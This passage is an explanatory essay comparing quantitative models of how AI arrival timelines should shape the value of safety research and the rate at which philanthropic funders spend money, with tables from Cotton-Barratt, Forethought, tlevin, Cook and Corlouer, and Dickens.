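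In other words, the chance of success grows with the logarithm of total effort, so the benefit of one more unit of work is proportional to 1 divided by the total. The value of extra work aimed at a particular arrival period is then proportional to

*p* × *n* / *r*

where *p* is the probability that AI arrives in that period, *n* is how relevant present work will be to the problem people then face, and *r* is all the work anyone will do on it before AI arrives.

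Cotton-Barratt called arrival within 20 years "soon" and arrival in 20 to 70 years "later". The value of extra work on soon, compared with later, is

(*p*soon / *p*later) × (*n*soon / *n*later) × (*r*later / *r*soon)

The effort ratio is upside down because the more work a problem will get, the less an extra unit adds.

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival, and that the later problem would get 10 times as much work in total. (The 1.5 reflects the nearsightedness that Ord described in 2014.) The result is

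0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

As Cotton-Barratt warns, this depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of effort. If it grew with the square root instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2, and the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable.

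### When work attracts more work

The calculation also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. That is often false, since researchers train students and write papers that draw others into the field. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model with the opposite assumption, that work grows exponentially and any extra work done today grows along with the total.

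Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work and someone adds one more. By the time the total would have reached 1,000, it is 1,001 in the first model. In the second it is 1,010, because the extra year has attracted nine others. The total is still 1 percent higher than it would have been, and with logarithmic returns a 1 percent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total is. The future total therefore drops out of the formula, and what matters is how much work people have already done, *h*:

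(*p*soon / *p*later) × (*h*later / *h*soon)

By the median estimate, the later problem had already received three times as much work as the earlier one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on later arrival is now about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier arrival.

The answer changes because the second model replaces a factor of 15 (1.5 × 10) with a factor of 3. Work on early arrival is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above about 6 percent in the first model, or above 25 percent in the second. The Oxford researchers' median works out at 18 percent, leaving aside the possibility that AI arrives in neither period. That is high enough in the first model but not in the second, so the choice depends on which model is closer to the truth.

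Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between them. The answer probably also differs between projects. A university course on AI safety might produce researchers for decades, while a fix for one system's flaws may not attract any. He concluded that people preparing for a later arrival should mostly try to attract attention and more workers.

The researchers' estimates differed by a factor of 10 for the relative probability of early arrival, and by a factor of more than 20 for how much more work the later problem would get. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. This suggests they may have needed a better forecast of other people's effort even more than one of AI.

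The risk of looking foolish was another reason to expect too little work on early arrival. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI comes soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99 percent chance of looking foolish, even if preparing was the right decision.

### The same calculation with today's probabilities

Many forecasters now expect AI well within 20 years, so the old boundary between soon and later is no longer much use. Cotton-Barratt called it somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to move it. The new calculation rests on these assumptions:

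- **Dates:** "Soon" means before about March 2031, and "later" means any time after that.
- **Probabilities:** Ord's chance of transformative AI within five years is about 20 percent. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research is roughly 50 percent by March 2031, according to the forum user tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*. A hypothetical third person says 80 percent.
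- **Effort:** Soon typically means three years away and later means fifteen. Total effort grows by 17.5 percent a year, the middle of the 10 to 25 percent range that Forethought gives for the past growth of the effective altruism community. Twelve more years of growth multiply it by about 7.
- **Relevance:** Present work is still 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival.
- **Past work:** The later problem has received either three times as much work as the early one, as in 2015, or the same amount.

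The table gives the value of extra work on early arrival, compared with later arrival. A figure above 1 favours early arrival.

| Forecast | Chance of soon | First model | Second model, three times as much past work on later | Second model, equal past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Greenblatt | 50% | 10.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 42 | 12 | 4 |

With Ord's probability, the two models still give different answers, much as they did in 2015. With Greenblatt's, early-arrival work comes out ahead in the first model and at least ties in the second. With a probability of 80 percent, it comes out ahead in both.

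The past-work assumption is probably the weakest. Researchers have spent the last several years studying language models, which are the systems most likely to matter if AI arrives soon. The early problem may therefore have received more work than the later one, which would lower every figure in the last column.

The growth rate is also uncertain. At 10 percent a year, Ord's figure in the first model is only 1.2, and at 25 percent it is 5.5. Growth could be even faster. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit funding platform, put safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and predicted that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for it. If most of that money arrives after 2031, work done before then is scarcer and more valuable.

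These ratios apply only to the next unit of work, so even a ratio of 10.5 doesn't mean everyone should switch. In the first model, Ord's advantage of 2.6 disappears once total effort on early arrival reaches 2.6 times its current level.

### Whether success is worth more on some dates

The calculations so far assume that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill drop this assumption in Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines. They focus on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

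| Date | What the world might be like | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | One of today's leading American companies gets there first. Takeoff is fast, few industries have adopted AI, and there are no binding treaties. | Direct work by experienced people, plans that use existing safety methods, shares in today's leading AI companies |
| End of 2035 | America probably leads, but China might. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. | Large-scale funding, outreach to students, support for junior politicians |
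| End of 2045 | America and China are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is slower, and AI is a familiar part of the economy. | A strong safety community in China, work on what happens after humanity avoids an AI takeover |

MacAskill and Taylor divide the ways of doing good into two kinds. The first is lowering the risk that AI takes over, which is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good. The second is improving that future, for example by preventing a coup, which is worth more if a takeover is unlikely. Success at either one therefore makes the other more valuable.

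To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the possible value lies in a near-best future. Each then estimates the chance of clearing four hurdles on the way to it. Each cell lists Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by a tiny group | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
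| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

Each row assumes success in the rows above it. The note lists Taylor's last figure as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to about 0.16. On these numbers, the future is worth roughly 30 to 50 percent more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027. A fast takeoff in 2027 makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045, China is more likely to lead, and both authors think extreme concentration of power is more likely there.

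Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks researchers and policy experts who can start immediately might well manage the larger cut. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. They may get more for their money on longer timelines, when they could also pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

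Taylor's figures are roughly four to five times as high as MacAskill's, but the ratios between dates are similar in both sets. This similarity is only mildly reassuring, since they worked on the question together. They say that 2027 could easily have come out best if they had done the exercise on a different day.

The estimate also depends on their view that a near-best future is worth vastly more than an ordinary one. For someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, the row on other catastrophes matters most, and it barely changes between dates. Even if we accept the estimate, a difference of 30 to 50 percent is small compared with the effort ratio. If it also applied to the rerun of Cotton-Barratt's first model, Ord's 2.6 would fall to somewhere between 1.75 and 2.

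### Weighting decisions instead of arrival

tlevin proposes dropping the arrival date and asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of these decisions come before AI can automate research and others come well after, so they don't follow the same distribution as the technology. Greenblatt's forecast implies roughly a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028, but he endorsed placing only about 15 percent of decision importance before 2029.

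The next step is to multiply each period's importance by the leverage people have in it, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The leverage figures are based on much the same reasons Cotton-Barratt gave. If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and it is easier to guess which companies and politicians will matter. But the numbers come from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong.

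The leverage figures make a large difference. If leverage before 2029 were 1 instead of 3, that period's share would be about 20 percent. A leverage of 1 might be more accurate for a funder, if Forethought is right that money is hard to spend well quickly.

The weights can change whether an individual should study. In tlevin's example, a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027 makes someone 40 percent more useful each year until the end of 2036, but they do nothing useful while studying. By decision importance alone, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the leverage weights, work scores 87 and the degree 61. Leverage before 2029 only has to exceed 1.2, far less than 3, for work to score higher.

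That result is more robust than the 44 percent figure, but it depends on the 40 percent benefit. If the degree doubled someone's usefulness, they would score about 87 either way.

### How fast to spend the money

A funder also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to invest for later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. With influence left out, the model is:

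- Money changes each year by *rM* − *x*, where *M* is the money left, *r* is the rate of return and *x* is spending.
- Research grows each year by *x*^0.3, so doubling the year's spending produces only 23 percent more research.
- If AI arrives when the stock of research is *R*, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*R* − *R*₀))).

The last formula describes an S-shaped curve. The first research hardly helps, further research helps a lot, and eventually more makes little difference. *R*₀ sets where the steep part is and *l* sets how steep it is. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success, weighting each year by the probability that AI arrives that year. In the full model, influence also fades, with a half-life of under three years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

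The table gives the best average share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent a year, and in some cases up to 35, compared with the 3 percent at most that they estimated funders were then spending. If the problem is hard, spending should be fastest when AI is near and slowest when it is far away. A funder with little time has to spend what it has, but one with more time may do better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

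The model has around 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His estimate of the starting budget was soon out of date, because more than half of the wealth he based it on belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the work came out. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats research by other people, especially for long timelines, because academics or companies might solve the problem without the funder.

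Cook later ran a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. So the 35 percent rate suits a funder who is confident that AI is both close and hard to make safe, and a less certain funder should spend far more slowly.

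### Why Dickens's rates are lower

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, reached lower figures in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021). If the median arrival date is 2050, his funder never spends more than about 3 percent a year. If it is ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

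Much of the gap probably comes from whether leftover money has value. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money has no value after AI arrives, so there is no reason to keep any. Dickens's funder can spend leftover money on other good things if humanity survives. In an earlier draft, Dickens also gave leftover money no value, and the funder spent much faster, sometimes everything at once.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, uses a simpler method for his own donations. He wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes his money irrelevant. If that is equally likely to happen in five or ten years, he spreads half his money over five years and half over ten, so he gives 15 percent of his starting wealth each year for the first five years and 5 percent each year for the next five. With a median of seven years and a more realistic spread of dates, he should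 give around 20 percent in the first year.

A commenter objected that Dickens had left out investment returns, and suggested that funds betting on AI might earn 50 to 100 percent a year. Dickens assumes about 5 percent after inflation. He replied that a fund's very high past returns are no reason to expect similar returns in the future, because other investors can see them too.

The three models give rates of roughly 5 percent, 20 percent, and 25 to 35 percent for median AGI arrival dates between seven and ten years away. Their assumptions about what money is for affect these rates at least as much as the arrival date does.

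A similar disagreement arose in 2026 over how much large donors should give away soon. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029. He expects AI investments to grow quickly, and thinks donors will later be able to buy huge amounts of AI labour. Carol N prefers 30 to 50 percent because many future donors already own AI shares, so their wealth will grow just as fast. In her example, a billion dollars is half of all philanthropic funding today, but if everyone waits while their shares grow tenfold, it becomes ten billion in a trillion-dollar pool.

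Both sides are planning for an intelligence explosion that may come soon. They disagree about whether money does more good before it or during it, and no forecast of the date can settle that disagreement. According to Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill worries that his argument might fail if giving well on a large scale requires practical experience that AI can't speed up.

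### What an accurate date is worth to a funder

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the spending model to estimate how much a funder loses by believing the wrong date. He compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. He found the best spending schedule for each, then calculated how well it would do if the other forecast were correct.

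| Correct forecast | Chance of success with the wrong schedule | With the right schedule | Gain from correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2027 | 17.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| Median 2039 | 12.7% | 17.2% | 35% |

The chances include a discount for other disasters that might make the work useless. Being wrongly sure of the early date is the worse mistake, because the funder spends money that could have grown for another decade. The summary at the top of Cook's post swaps the two gains, putting them at 40 and 20 percent. This is probably a slip, since the calculations and the discussion both match the table.

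The large gain of 20 to 40 percent depends on going from certainty in one forecast to certainty in the other, which few people do. When a funder's confidence in the early forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points, Cook found little or no gain. Even moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence made very little difference.

As in this case, small departures from the best plan usually lose almost nothing. As a rough guide, suppose the loss grows with the square of the error. If an error of 100 points causes a 35 percent loss, an error of 10 points causes a loss of about a third of 1 percent. Most new evidence about timelines produces small changes like this, so a funder who already takes both forecasts seriously gains little from following every update.

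Cook also notes that the whole field was spending too slowly even for the later forecast. If so, funders should have spent more whichever forecast they believed, and expecting AI too late probably did more harm in practice than his calculation implies.

### A worked example

A small shift matters more when a choice is all or nothing. Suppose a funder must spend its entire $10 million on one of two projects. The first tests existing safety methods and the second trains new researchers. The table shows scores for how much good each would do.

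| Project | AI arrives within five years | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Test existing methods | 10 | 4 |
| Train new researchers | 0 | 10 |

If the chance of arrival within five years is 50 percent, testing is worth 7 on average and training is worth 5, so the funder should choose testing. Training is better only if the chance is below 37.5 percent.

A perfect forecast would let the funder score 10 in either case. It would therefore be worth 3 points, about as much as an extra $4.3 million if the good done is proportional to the money. Real forecasts are less reliable. Suppose a study will produce a forecast of either "soon" or "later", and is equally likely to be right whichever is true.

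| Accuracy of the study | Best project if the answer is "later" | Average score | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Testing | 7 | 0 |
| 70% | Training | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | Training | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 100% | Training | 10 | 3 |

The study with 60 percent accuracy is worth nothing because the funder would choose testing whatever the result. A "later" result would lower the chance of early arrival from 50 to 40 percent, which is still above the 37.5 percent threshold for choosing testing. The study with 70 percent accuracy is worth 0.6 points, or about $860,000.

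That study would be worth nothing to someone who started at 20 percent, as Ord does, or at 80 percent, because neither answer would move them across the 37.5 percent threshold. A "soon" answer would, however, bring the person who started at 20 percent up to about 37 percent. A modest improvement in forecasting mostly helps people who are near the point where their decision would change.

The study also has to be quick. If it takes a year, and the delay lowers the value of testing from 10 to 8 when AI arrives early, the average score with the study is 6.9, so the funder would do slightly better to start testing immediately.

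The four scores, the study's accuracy and the loss from delay are invented. The 50 percent matches Greenblatt's forecast, which is also a judgement. The study's accuracy is especially hard to estimate because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. If the funder could split the money between the projects, and each project's first few million did the most good, the study would probably be worth less.

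The funder may find it easier to improve its estimates of the scores than its forecast of the date, because it can check what people trained by earlier programmes went on to do. Suppose the 10 for training is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a poor programme that would score 4 and an excellent one that would score 16. Finding out which it is would raise the average score from 7 to 7.5, because the funder could choose training when the programme is excellent. That is nearly as much as the 70 percent study of the date would add.
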